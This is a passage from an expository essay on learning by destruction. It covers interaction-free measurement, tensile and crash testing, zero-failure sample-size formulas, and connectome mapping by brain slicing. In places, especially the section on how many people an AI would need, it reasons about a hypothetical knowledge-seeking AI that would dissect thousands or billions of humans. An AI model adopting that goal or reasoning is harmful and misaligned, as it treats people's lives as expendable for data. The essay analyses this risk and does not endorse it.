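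The test sends one photon at a half-silvered mirror, which splits its path in two. One path runs through the bomb's trigger. The paths meet again at a second half-silvered mirror, with a detector on each side. If the bomb is a dud, the photon travels both paths as a wave. The experimenter has adjusted the mirrors so that the two parts of the wave then cancel at detector 2, and the photon always reaches detector 1.

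A working bomb blocks one path, so there is nothing to cancel. The photon has these possible fates:

- With probability 1/2 it hits the trigger and the bomb explodes.
- With probability 1/4 it takes the other path and reaches detector 2. A dud could never cause this, so the bomb must work, and it is still intact.
- With probability 1/4 it takes the other path and reaches detector 1. A dud would have given the same result, so the bomb remains undecided.

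The experimenter can retest a bomb if the result is inconclusive. Repeating the test until every working bomb has either exploded or passed certifies $1/4+1/16+1/64+\dots=1/3$ of them and destroys the other two-thirds.

*Diffraction-Based Interaction-Free Measurements* (2019) notes that later designs do much better by using the quantum Zeno effect, in which repeated checks hold a system in its original state. In an ideal version, the photon passes the bomb $n$ times, and each pass shifts only a small part of its wave onto the bomb's path. If the bomb is a dud, these parts build up until the whole photon has crossed over. A working bomb prevents this, and the photon stays on its original path. The bomb survives with probability $\cos^{2n}(\pi/2n)$, which is about 91% for 25 passes and approaches 100% as $n$ grows.

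So an observer can sometimes learn that a thing would explode without exploding it. *Quantum Measurements* mentions a possible peaceful use, X-raying someone without the risk of harm from absorbed X-rays. But the test works this well because a bomb stops the photon completely and a dud doesn't stop it at all. Living tissue absorbs a little almost everywhere, and an anatomist wants to distinguish slightly different amounts of absorption. The test also couldn't show whether a match lights, since a single photon can't light one.

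### What the limits mean for a brain

Nobody can copy the exact quantum state of a living brain, or learn it without changing it, but a model of the brain's wiring would need much less detail. A synaptic vesicle, one of the tiny sacs of chemical messenger at the junction between two neurons, is about 40 nanometres across. Fixing its position to within a nanometre would disturb its speed by roughly 1.5 micrometres per second. Heat already jostles it at around 35 centimetres per second, over 200,000 times as much. Finding out whether two neurons are connected would require even less disturbance. The quantum limits would matter only if the mind depended on fragile quantum states, as a few theorists have proposed.

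In X-ray experiments by Bosch and colleagues, structures resembling synapses became visible at 380 million grays, more than 80 million times the dose that kills half of the people exposed. Annotators still found only about two-thirds of the synapses, even though the tissue was stained, which makes them easier to see. Spreading the dose over a lifetime would not work either. Egerton and Nave mention that radiotherapy for one brain cancer delivers 2 grays a day for 30 days. If a brain could take 2 grays every day indefinitely, which it can't, reaching 380 million would take about 520,000 years.

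Physics therefore requires a fatal dose for X-ray imaging at that resolution, but other methods might not be fatal. The dose calculation assumes a particular probe, a single object and a chosen level of detail, and changing any of these changes the result. Coarser images need far less radiation, which is why hospitals can scan living patients. No known law rules out an undiscovered probe that could reveal synapses while depositing less energy, though such a probe may be impossible to build. With present-day instruments, an agent that wants to map every synapse soon can do so only by killing the brain.

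## Destructive testing: breaking some items to learn about the rest

An agent that has to kill a brain to map it may not need to map every brain. Manufacturers make a similar choice when a test destroys the product, and they have worked out how many items they must break to trust the rest.

### Pulling a steel bar apart

For a tensile test, a machinist first cuts the metal to a standard shape. The usual specimen in the 2024 edition of ASTM's standard is a round bar with thick ends for gripping and a narrower middle section, 12.5 millimetres across, where the bar is meant to break. A technician measures the diameter, makes two marks 50 millimetres apart and fixes the ends in the machine. The pull has to run along the bar's centre line, because an error of 0.025 millimetres adds 1.5% to the stress. The machine then stretches the bar until it breaks. Finally, the technician fits the broken ends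 back together and measures the distance between the marks to find how far the metal stretched, according to ADMET's *How to Perform ASTM E8 Metal Tensile Testing*.

Suppose the force peaked at 61,400 newtons, the marks ended up 62 millimetres apart, and the bar had narrowed to 8 millimetres at the break. Dividing the force by the original cross-section gives a tensile strength of about 500 newtons per square millimetre. The bar grew 24% longer and lost 59% of its cross-section at the narrowest point. The last two figures measure ductility, which affects whether an overloaded part snaps without warning or bends visibly first. Measuring any of these three properties requires damaging the bar.

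### Crashing a car

On 8 April 2025, engineers in Ohio ran a new Nissan Murano into a wall at 56.66 kilometres per hour for the US government's safety ratings (Shultz, 2025, *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Frontal Barrier Impact Test*). Beforehand, they filled the tank with solvent instead of petrol, and put a dummy the size of an average man in the driver's seat and one the size of a small woman beside it. The dummies and the car recorded 102 channels of data, 160 sensors in the wall measured the force, and 16 cameras filmed at 1,000 frames per second.

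The front of the car crumpled by up to 447 millimetres, but the door openings kept their width. The head injury score was 186 for the driver and 373 for the passenger, against a limit of 700. No solvent leaked, even when the engineers later rolled the car slowly through a full turn. Someone inspecting an intact Murano could measure the metal and check that the airbags were there, but only a crash shows whether the metal folds, the belts tighten and the airbags inflate in the right order within a fraction of a second.

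A sensor in the passenger dummy's head failed after 200 milliseconds. The engineers could not crash the same car again, so they had to calculate the dummy's head injury score from shortened data. Answering a different question also requires another car. For example, IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol* (2016), from an institute funded by American insurers, specifies a crash at 64.4 kilometres per hour in which only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier.

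### How many items to break

Suppose that a fraction $R$ of a very large batch would pass a test. Engineers call $R$ the *reliability*. If they pick $n$ items at random, the chance that all of them pass is $R^n$. To claim reliability $R$ with confidence $C$, they need enough items that a batch with reliability $R$ or worse would have at most a $1-C$ chance of getting through without a failure. So $R^n\le 1-C$, and the smallest suitable $n$ is

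$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R},$$

rounded up. Jose (2023) gives two common cases: 22 items for 90% reliability at 90% confidence, and 59 items for 95% reliability at 95% confidence. Claiming 99% reliability at 95% confidence takes 299. *Sample size required for no failures*, a help page for a statistics package, describes a batch of LEDs that must survive a million on/off cycles. The test uses up most or all of each lamp's life, and showing 99.9% reliability at 95% confidence would take 2,995 lamps.

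At 95% confidence, $n$ is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate that the engineers want to rule out. Ruling out a failure rate one-tenth as large therefore takes about ten times as many items. Raising the confidence level has a smaller effect. For 95% reliability, going from 95% to 99% confidence increases $n$ only from 59 to 90.

The formula applies only if nothing fails. According to the engineering website Accendo Reliability, it is bad practice to keep the same claim after a failure and just lower the confidence. A plan that allows for one failure from the start needs 93 items instead of 59.

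Earlier knowledge can reduce the number of items that must be tested. *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997) develops a Bayesian version of the test, which starts by assigning a probability to each possible reliability. If the engineers start by treating every reliability as equally likely, they test only one fewer item. But if 40 items from the same production line have already passed, they need to test only 18 more.

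One crash test is very weak evidence by this standard. If engineers knew only that one Murano had passed, the most they could claim with 95% confidence is that at least 5% of Muranos would. They can reasonably believe much more because they also know how far the car was from failing and that the factory builds the others to the same design. The inference from one car to the rest depends mostly on that uniformity.

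### Small batches

The formula assumes that removing the sample hardly changes the batch. In a lot of 100 items with 5 defective ones, the chance that a random sample of $n$ misses all five is

$$\binom{95}{n}\bigg/\binom{100}{n}.$$

The chance of finding no defective items is 5.07% if the engineers test 44 items and 4.62% if they test 45. They must break 45 of the 100 items to have at least a 95% chance of finding at least one defective item.

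Darby (2010), in *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability*, worked out such numbers for Sandia National Laboratories, which tests American nuclear weapons, after a study of what a smaller stockpile would mean for testing. These are his figures for claiming 95% reliability at 90% confidence when no sampled weapon is defective:

| Number in the stockpile | Number to test | Share tested |
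|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 90% |
| 40 | 27 | 68% |
| 100 | 37 | 37% |
| 200 | 41 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 44 | 4% |

A small stockpile needs fewer tests than a large one, but they take up a much larger share of it. Darby found that an older Sandia method gave 32 tests for a stockpile of 100 when 37 were needed, an error that would hardly matter for a large stockpile.

Destroying the sample also weakens the claim about the remaining items. Suppose engineers destructively test 37 items from a lot of 100, and all 37 pass. They can say with 90% confidence that the original lot had no more than five defective items. But any defective items must be among the remaining 63, so, as Darby notes, they can claim a reliability of only a little over 92% for those. To claim 95% for the remaining items, they would have to break 54 and keep 46.

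With a lot of one, the engineers can learn whether the item was good, but they have nothing left to use.

### When the items are not interchangeable

To learn about the items they keep, engineers must assume that the ones they break do not differ systematically in any way that affects the result. The items need not be identical, since the sampling calculation allows for a mix of good and defective ones. Random selection makes a systematic difference unlikely, but only within the batch sampled. If engineers test Monday's production and sell Tuesday's, they are also assuming that the production process did not change between the two days.

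Steel can vary even within a single piece. ASTM's default is to cut the specimen from the centre of products up to 40 millimetres thick, and from midway between the centre and the surface of thicker ones. This makes results from different pieces comparable.

Bridges are much less alike than steel bars from one batch. Two bridges built from the same drawings stand on different ground, carry different traffic and rust in different places. Breaking one would show engineers a lot about the design, but not whether the other has a cracked weld. A conservator may be able to identify the pigment in a painting from a speck taken at the edge, assuming the artist used the same paint elsewhere on the canvas. But the conservator can't cut up another painting to find out what lies under the surface of this one.

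People are interchangeable for some questions but not for others. Medical students learn where the liver is from donated bodies, and what they learn applies to nearly all their future patients. But they couldn't learn what a particular patient remembers about her childhood from someone else's body.

Even a perfect sample gives only a probability that a particular item will work, which matters when someone's life depends on that item. A claim of 95% reliability is about the batch, and it allows one item in twenty to fail.

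### Testing things that nobody can replace

Engineers still have to decide whether to trust a unique structure. They have three main ways to do this without breaking it, and each gives them less information than breaking it would.

A *proof load* is somewhat greater than a structure should ever have to carry, but less than it should be able to bear. If a bridge needs to carry 40 tonnes and holds 50 without lasting damage, the engineers know it was strong enough that day, but not whether it would have failed at 60 tonnes or 200. Suppose its strength is equally likely to be in any of 16 ranges, and the proof load tests only whether it is in the lowest. Breaking the bridge to find the right range would yield 4 bits of information, while the proof load yields about 0.34 bits on average. The engineers accept the smaller amount because it answers the question they care about and they want to keep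 the bridge. An agent with a completeness objective would count the other 3.66 bits as a loss.

A *witness sample* is a piece of material that shares a structure's origin or history and that engineers can break without damaging the structure. Builders fill small moulds with the same concrete that goes into a bridge, let it harden and crush it. Operators of nuclear power stations place steel specimens inside the reactor vessel, where radiation makes them brittle along with the vessel wall, and remove some over the years to break them. Such samples show what has happened to the material, but they may not reveal faults in how workers assembled the structure.

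Breaking some objects can make it possible to learn about other individual objects without breaking them. In *non-destructive inspection*, engineers look for hidden flaws with X-rays, ultrasound or other probes. An ultrasonic instrument sends sound into metal and records the echoes, but an echo doesn't by itself show how deep a crack is. To interpret the echoes, engineers scan flawed specimens, cut or break them open, and compare the echoes with the cracks they find. They can then estimate the size of cracks in a bridge that stays in use. They have to assume only that cracks in the bridge reflect sound in the same way as cracks in the specimens, which is much easier to defend than assuming that the bridge is like other bridges.

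Researchers similarly set the injury limits for crash dummies partly from experiments on donated human bodies, so engineers can now estimate the risk to a passenger without putting a person in the car.

### How many people an AI would need

The same arithmetic applies to an AI that studies people by taking them apart. Astral Codex Ten suggested that a curious AI might "dissect a few thousand humans", which is a sensible number for learning about humans in general. If the AI chose 2,995 people at random, it would have a 95% chance of including at least one person with any given trait that one human in a thousand has. It would need far fewer people to learn about traits that nearly everyone shares, such as the general layout of the brain.

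The same post also predicts that such an AI would scan all humans, which fits an agent that wants knowledge of every individual. A sample is not enough for this goal, because the AI also wants to know about the people outside it. Suppose that dissection is the only way to learn the details of a person's brain, and that each brain contains some information about humans in general and some that is true only of that person. After enough dissections, another brain adds almost nothing to the general information, but it still adds all the information specific to that person. The yield $H$ in the condition for dismantling therefore falls towards zero for an agent that wants to know about humans in general, but stays high for one that wants to know about individuals, however many people it has already dissected.

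An instruction to "understand humanity" could mean learning about people in general or learning about each person. If the AI could learn what it wanted only by dissection, the first goal would lead it to kill thousands of people and the second billions. The AI might avoid some of these deaths by dissecting a small sample to learn how to interpret harmless scans of everyone else, as engineers break some parts to learn how to interpret scans for cracks in the rest. This would work only to the extent that the scans reveal what makes each person different, and the AI would also have to be willing to wait for gentler methods to be developed.

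Even learning about humans in general could require the AI to dissect most of them if it wants enough detail. If one person in a thousand has a trait, about 8 million people have it, but the sample of 2,995 still has a 5% chance of missing it. For a trait that one person in a million has, the AI would need to dissect about 3 million people to have a 95% chance of finding it. If only one person in the world has the trait and the AI doesn't know who, it would have to dissect 95% of humanity for the same chance.

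The formula gives the smallest sample that supports a claim, and a manufacturer stops there because it can't sell the items it breaks. An AI that placed no value on people would have no such reason to stop. It would continue until dissecting another person was no longer worth the effort, which could be well past the first few thousand.

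## Scanning a brain by slicing it

How much an AI could learn by dissecting brains depends on what information anyone can extract from the pieces. Neuroscientists use the pieces to draw a *connectome*, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses (junctions) between them. Some also want to build a *brain emulation*, a computer model that reproduces a brain's components and their causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. With present methods, they can make the map only from dead tissue, but an emulation also needs some data that they can collect only from a living animal.

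### Why living scans miss the synapses

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put the width of a synapse at 200 to 800 nanometres. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry signals from one neuron to others, are about 50 nanometres wide. To trace them, researchers need images built from voxels, which are cubes, 10 to 20 nanometres across.

Functional MRI, which tracks activity in a living brain through changes in blood oxygen, shows far less detail than slicing does. The sharpest scanners have voxels about half a millimetre wide, each large enough to hold 125 trillion 10-nanometre cubes. Each voxel blends the activity of hundreds or thousands of neurons. The signal also takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, so a single image can reflect more than 20 spoken words. Electrodes on the scalp respond within milliseconds, but they combine the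 signals of millions of neurons.

Light microscopes can show individual neurons at work in a living animal. However, brain tissue scatters light, so even the best methods reach only 1 to 1.3 millimetres deep. These methods also require surgery to open the skull and, usually, genetic engineering to make active neurons glow. An ordinary light microscope can't distinguish points less than about 250 nanometres apart, so it can't trace the finest fibres.

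An electrode inside the brain can detect signals from individual neurons, but only nearby ones. During operations on human patients, researchers have used a single probe to record about 100 of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons at once.

Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible. Their judgement is based on the methods they surveyed, and a new kind of probe could prove it wrong. But they also point to a lasting advantage of dead tissue, which researchers can spend years cutting and imaging without having to keep anything alive.

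### From a brain to a wiring diagram

The process begins with *fixation*. As technicians kill the animal, they fill its blood vessels with chemicals that hold the tissue's structure in place. They then remove the brain, *stain* it with osmium or another heavy metal to make the cell membranes stand out, and set it in resin so it is hard enough to cut very thinly.

Laboratories cut it in several ways:

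- *Serial sectioning.* A diamond knife cuts slices 30 to 100 nanometres thick, and technicians collect them on tape, grids or silicon wafers.
- *Block-face imaging.* The microscope photographs the top of the block, a knife inside the microscope shaves off 25 to 100 nanometres, and the microscope photographs the new surface. Nobody keeps the shavings.
- *Ion-beam milling.* A beam of ions strips away 5 to 20 nanometres between photographs. This gives the finest detail in depth, but none of the imaged tissue remains.

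Serial sectioning cuts the brain into slices, and if an image is bad, technicians can photograph the slice on its wafer again. Ion-beam milling destroys each layer after it is imaged, so a bad image can't be retaken.

The most advanced electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once. They can record up to 3.6 billion voxels per second in bursts, but Zanichelli and colleagues estimate an average of only 100 to 200 million after accounting for downtime and time spent changing samples.

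Software then has to put the images back together. This step, *alignment*, causes many of the later errors, because a fibre that crosses a badly aligned seam can appear to continue into its neighbour. In IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, Michał Januszewski of Google Research explains that his team used a generative AI model to fill the small gaps between blocks of fly tissue so that the tissue looked seamless. This makes the fibres easier to trace, but the filled-in parts are guesses.

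In *segmentation*, a neural network predicts which voxels belong to the same neuron. It can split one neuron into pieces or merge two into one. Even rare errors add up, because an axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 slices, each 20 nanometres thick. If the software had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the axon at each slice, it would follow the whole axon less than 1% of the time. To succeed 95% of the time, it would need an error rate of about one in a million per slice.

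People correct the remaining errors, a step called *proofreading*. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost of an electron microscopy project. Correcting just the local branches of one mouse neuron's axon can take about 40 hours, which costs $400 at $10 an hour. In a 2025 preprint, Januszewski and colleagues reported that an AI system called PATHFINDER made proofreading 84 times as productive, but other groups have not yet shown that it works as well on other data.

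### Making the tissue bigger

*Expansion microscopy* enlarges the tissue until its synapses can be seen with an ordinary light microscope instead of an electron microscope. Researchers fix the tissue, embed it in a gel that absorbs water, loosen its proteins and let the gel swell. If the tissue swells 16-fold in each direction, two points that were 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to distinguish them.

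With a method of this kind called LICONN, researchers imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. They recorded about 17 million voxels per second, which is much slower than a 91-beam electron microscope, but they used standard equipment. They could also label particular proteins to distinguish synapses that excite a neuron from those that inhibit it, and to find gap junctions, direct electrical links between cells that are hard to see with an electron microscope.

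The method may be difficult to scale up. A 16-fold expansion in each direction multiplies the volume by 4,096, so a mouse brain would swell to about two litres and a human brain to about five cubic metres. Researchers have never tried the method on anything close to the size of a human brain.

Expansion also works with *barcoding*, which could reduce the need for proofreading. The research organisation E11 Bio uses viruses to make each neuron produce its own combination of up to 18 proteins. Software can then recognise the same neuron on both sides of a gap, even if it can't follow the fibre across. Researchers have to give the animal the viruses while it is alive, so they must plan this part of the map before they kill it.

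### What researchers have mapped

The table compares four landmark maps, using figures from Zanichelli and colleagues. The data sizes for the worm and the fly are estimates that assume 10-nanometre voxels.

| Tissue | Neurons | Synapses | Image data | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole worm (1986) | About 300 | About 5,000 chemical synapses | 4–12 terabytes | All traced by hand |
| Brain of a female fly (2024) | About 140,000 | Over 50 million | About 80 terabytes | 33 person-years |
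| 1 mm³ of mouse cortex (2025) | About 120,000 | 523 million, counted by software | Over 1,000 terabytes | About 1,700 axons by January 2025 |
| 1 mm³ of human cortex (2024) | About 16,000 cells | 150 million, counted by software | Over 1,400 terabytes | 104 cells at first release |

The worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, is about a millimetre long. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues in Cambridge took 15 years to map its nervous system. They had hoped to trace the neurons by computer, but theirs had only 64 kilobytes of memory. Gerry Rubin, then a graduate student at the laboratory, recalls in the IBTimes Australia article that they printed the images and circled the neurons with coloured markers. The work cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in 2025 prices, or about $5 million in total.

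The researchers combined images from several worms, so the result describes the species rather than any individual. This was reasonable because these worms have very similar nervous systems, although some synapses differ even between genetically identical worms. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that mapping more worms may be less useful to science than mapping more animals whose wiring varies more.

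The 2024 map, FlyWire, was the first of a complete adult fly brain. Davi Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images used to build it, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Software did most of the tracing, and proofreaders spent an average of 19 minutes on each neuron, a rate at which proofreading the worm's neurons would take about 95 hours.

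The mouse and human samples are much less complete. The MICrONS consortium mapped about 0.2% of a mouse brain. The human sample was about a millionth of a brain. Surgeons had removed it from a patient's temporal lobe during an operation for epilepsy. The researchers could therefore slice human cortex without killing anyone, but they could use only what the surgeons had removed.

In September 2026, researchers at the Janelia Research Campus, Google and other institutions published a map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* gives a total of more than 166,000 neurons, including those in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Press accounts differ on the number of connections and how long the work took. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* gives more than 300 million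 connections and about four years, while a Russian article, *10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей* (2026), gives about 125 million connections and ten years.

The Russian article also reports that most types of neuron appear in both sexes, though some connect to different neighbours in males and females. With so few flies mapped, it is hard to tell whether a particular difference comes from sex or from the individual fly. The researchers told The New Indian Express that they would need many more maps to measure natural variation. Bock now has a $19 million project to help with such comparisons. He plans smaller studies for researchers who don't have their own equipment, rather than another whole-brain map.

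### What a mouse or human brain would take

A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. Imaging it at 10 nanometres per voxel would produce about one exabyte of data, or a million terabytes. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), gives half that figure, which would match storing one byte per voxel instead of two. Twenty of the 91-beam microscopes, running continuously, could image the brain in about four years at their highest average speed, or eight years at half that speed.

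The cost of scanning a mouse brain depends mainly on proofreading, and therefore on how much of it can be automated. The full report cites an estimate of more than $1 billion for this step alone. That could be too low. Correcting the 8.6 million neurons in the mouse's neocortex at $400 each would cost about $3.4 billion, although many should be easier to correct than the neurons used to set that price. If PATHFINDER's 84-fold improvement held for all of them, the same work would cost about $41 million.

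Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that scanning a human brain would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of images. They cite an estimate of about 16 zettabytes for all the digital storage in the world in 2025. A compression method that shrinks such images 128-fold could reduce the scan to about 16 to 22 exabytes (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes). Finishing the imaging within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at recent speeds. They put the price of an advanced microscope at $0.5 million to $10 million, so the microscopes would cost between $15 billion and $300 billion. Proofreading 86 billion neurons at even $100 each would cost $8.6 trillion, so a human connectome is affordable only if software does nearly all the proofreading.

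The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg set out the first detailed plan for such a project in 2008, in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. At the time, the only complete connectome was the worm's. They distinguished an emulation, which reproduces the causes of a brain's behaviour, from a simulation, which need only match the behaviour. They also listed the levels of detail an emulation might need, from the connections between brain regions to the quantum states of molecules.

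Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that the cost per neuron had fallen to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. They also estimated that recordings of living neurons now capture data about 100 times as fast as in 2008. Researchers have run a model with 86 billion simplified neurons, 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. But they had to estimate its connections from MRI and other coarse scans, since no human wiring diagram exists. It is also still unclear which biological details an emulation needs.

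### What a perfect map leaves out

The worm's wiring diagram has been available for forty years, but nobody has built a faithful emulation of the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, has built a simulated worm that can crawl. It can't yet find food by following chemicals, seek a comfortable temperature or learn. A newer model reproduces a real worm's zigzag path and some of its responses to what it senses.

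A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not how strongly each affects the others. Researchers have electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's voltage, so modellers borrow values from other species. Electron microscope images also show little about which signalling chemicals a neuron releases or which receptors it has. The worm makes more than 300 *neuropeptides*, signalling molecules that can act on distant neurons without a synapse.

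Francesco Randi and colleagues tested how much this matters in an experiment published in 2023. They used worms whose neurons contained a protein that made them fire under light and an indicator that glowed when they were active. They switched on one neuron at a time and watched which others responded, measuring the effect of one neuron on another for 23,433 pairs in the worm's head.

The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted. Some neurons responded to others they had no direct connection to. Randi's team repeated the experiment with mutant worms whose neurons could not release their packets of neuropeptides, and some of these responses disappeared. Models based on the measured signals also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than models based on the wiring.

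This is good evidence that wiring alone is not enough to predict the signals between neurons, but it doesn't rule out getting the missing information from dead tissue. A map that also recorded every neuropeptide and receptor might predict many of the signals that Randi's team found. Researchers would still need living worms to check those predictions.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording raised a different problem in 2017, in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early video games. Hobbyists had stripped the casing from one, photographed its circuits and reconstructed the connections between its 3,510 transistors. This gave Jonas and Kording a complete wiring diagram and a working simulation of the chip. They applied standard neuroscience methods to see whether they would reveal how it worked.

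In one test, the researchers removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Some transistors were essential for only one of the games. Each of these transistors does a simple job that has nothing to do with any particular game, but only one game happened to depend on it. A neuroscientist who found the same pattern in a brain might wrongly conclude that some cells were "*Donkey Kong*" cells. The other methods also found patterns without revealing how the chip was organised.

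The study casts more doubt on understanding a system this way than on predicting its behavior. The simulation ran the games correctly because engineers already knew exactly how a transistor behaves and needed only the wiring. An agent with a completeness objective might be satisfied with such a simulation even if the agent could not explain it. Neuroscientists can't yet simulate a brain this way because they don't know how each neuron responds to its inputs.

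### When wiring predicts behaviour

A rough guess about how neurons behave is sometimes good enough. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a model of the fly brain from more than 127,000 neurons in the FlyWire map. They gave every neuron the same simple rule: it adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires if it reaches a threshold. They used the number of synapses between two neurons to set the strength of their connection, and a separate prediction of each neuron's signalling chemical to decide whether it excited or inhibited the next one.

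Shiu's team had only one number left to adjust, which was how much a single synapse affected its target. Using what they already knew about feeding, they set it so that a neuron that helps extend the mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum rate when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. They then switched simulated neurons on and off and compared the results with experiments on real flies.

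The model got 91% of 164 predictions right. It also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons would inhibit feeding, and experiments supported this. But the simulated neurons never fired without outside input. The model also had no gap junctions and almost none of the slower chemical signals that had mattered in the worm.

Shiu is also an author of the *State of Brain Emulation* report, which describes these results as encouraging. The results are impressive, but the tests concentrated on feeding and antenna cleaning. In both, a sensory signal leads fairly directly to a movement, so the wiring probably matters more than it would for a fly's mood or memory. Shiu's team could also choose behaviours that researchers already understood well, while Randi's team measured thousands of pairs of neurons, whatever the neurons did. The two results are compatible because the wiring can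 show which neurons will drive a familiar reflex without predicting activity throughout the brain.

Pospisil and colleagues (2024) propose stimulating neurons in living flies to measure how strongly each neuron affects the others. Testing every pair among 140,000 neurons would be impossible, but only about 0.01% of pairs are directly connected. If neurons without a direct connection have little direct effect on each other, researchers can skip those pairs and do about one ten-thousandth of the work. Randi's results are a reason for caution, because some signals in the worm passed between neurons that this shortcut would skip.

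Even if the shortcut works, it combines a map of one dead fly's brain with experiments on other, living flies. To model one particular fly this way, researchers would have to experiment on it before slicing its brain.

### Recording first, slicing afterwards

MICrONS recorded neural activity and mapped wiring in the same mouse. Over six days, the researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse's visual cortex, in 14 sessions of 80 minutes each. The mouse's head was held still, but it could run on a treadmill. They then killed the mouse, sliced the recorded cubic millimetre and mapped its wiring. By matching neurons in the two sets of images, they could compare what a neuron responded to with what it was connected to.

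The researchers had to record neural activity before fixing the tissue, because fixation stops it. The recordings were also useful without the slices. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on recordings from the visual cortex of eight mice, made while the mice watched videos. The network predicted how the neurons would respond to new videos without using a wiring diagram.

An agent that wanted a complete model of the brain would probably proceed in the same order. It would record the animal's normal activity, stimulate neurons to see how others responded, and slice the brain last. It would need the stimulation because passive recordings often fit many different models equally well. In the simple model of a knowledge-seeking agent, the strategy that did best was also to watch until there was too little left to learn by watching, and then dismantle the system. But the MICrONS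 experiment differs from that model in three ways.

Recording neurons this way can also harm the mouse. Researchers have to put a window in its skull and make its neurons produce a glowing protein, and too much light can injure the cells. An agent that wanted detailed recordings might therefore damage an animal long before slicing its brain.

Second, recording made the slices more informative, an effect the simple model left out. A wiring diagram is easier to interpret if researchers know what the neurons were doing, and the recordings are easier to explain with the wiring. An agent would gain more from slicing a brain it had already recorded than one it knew nothing about. This gives it a reason to delay slicing at first, but a stronger reason to slice the brain eventually.

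Third, the researchers stopped long before they had seen everything. Their recordings totaled less than 19 hours, about a thousandth of a laboratory mouse's life of two to three years. They didn't need to learn everything about the animal, because they were studying how visual cortex works in general. Someone modeling that particular mouse could have found out much more by keeping it alive, including how its wiring changed as it learned.

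The balance between recording and slicing could differ for larger brains. Researchers can already record from most of a zebrafish larva's brain, but only from about 1% of the neurons in a mouse and a far smaller fraction in a human. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend learning how structure determines activity in small animals, then using that to infer the activity of larger brains from their structure. If this works, a model-builder will have less reason to keep a large brain alive, because they will be able to learn both its wiring and roughly how it behaved from the slices. Otherwise, slicing will destroy information about the brain's activity that nobody knows how to recover.

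A model-builder could not tell from the slices which had happened. To test an emulation, researchers need to compare its responses with the original's, preferably in situations they did not use to build it. They could set aside some recordings for this before killing the animal, but, as with Molaison, they could not test any new idea on it afterwards.

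## Why some questions cannot be answered by watching

A lifelong recording of every neuron in a living brain might still not show which neurons drive which others. Different causes can produce exactly the same observations, so more data would not help. A researcher may be able to tell the causes apart only by changing something in the system.

### Two explanations for one table

Suppose a researcher records two neurons, X and Y, and notes whether each is active in each second. After a very long recording, she has these results:

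| | Y active | Y silent |
|---|---|---|
| **X active** | 40% | 10% |
| **X silent** | 10% | 40% |

Perhaps X drives Y. X is active half the time for reasons of its own, and Y matches it 80% of the time, so both are active in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the seconds. But perhaps Y drives X. If Y is active half the time and X matches it 80% of the time, the result is again 40%, and the other three cells also agree. This works for any table of two variables, because

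$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

The middle expression generates X and then Y from it, while the one on the right generates Y and then X.

A longer recording would make the percentages more precise, but both explanations would still fit. A quantity is *identifiable* from some kind of data if enough of that data would determine its value uniquely. The effect of X on Y is not identifiable from this table.

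Now the researcher uses an electrode to force X to be active, whatever it would have done otherwise. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X=1). Y will be active 80% of the time if X drives Y, but if Y drives X, forcing X has no effect on Y, which will still be active 50% of the time.

A hidden third neuron could also drive both X and Y. Suppose X always copies it and Y matches it 80% of the time. Forcing X then leaves Y at 50%, just as it would if Y drove X, so the researcher also needs to force Y. X will then rise to 80% if Y drives it, but stay at 50% if the hidden neuron drives both.

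If X always fires just before Y, then Y doesn't make X fire. But the hidden neuron's signal might reach X first, so the order alone doesn't show that X drives Y.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl divides questions about causes into three levels. At the first, *seeing*, we ask what we can learn about Y by observing X. At the second, *doing*, we ask what would happen to Y if someone set X. At the third, *imagining*, we ask what would have happened to Y if X had been different, given what actually happened.

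*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the levels with an imaginary drug. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. The drug helps them but harms everyone else. Doctors mostly prescribe it for high blood pressure, which in this example only resistant patients have. As a result, 74% of the patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. Someone who only looked at the records would wrongly conclude that the drug improves overall survival.

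The third level covers questions such as whether the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken the drug. In this example, only about 2% would have. No experiment could measure that figure directly, because nobody can go back and treat those patients.

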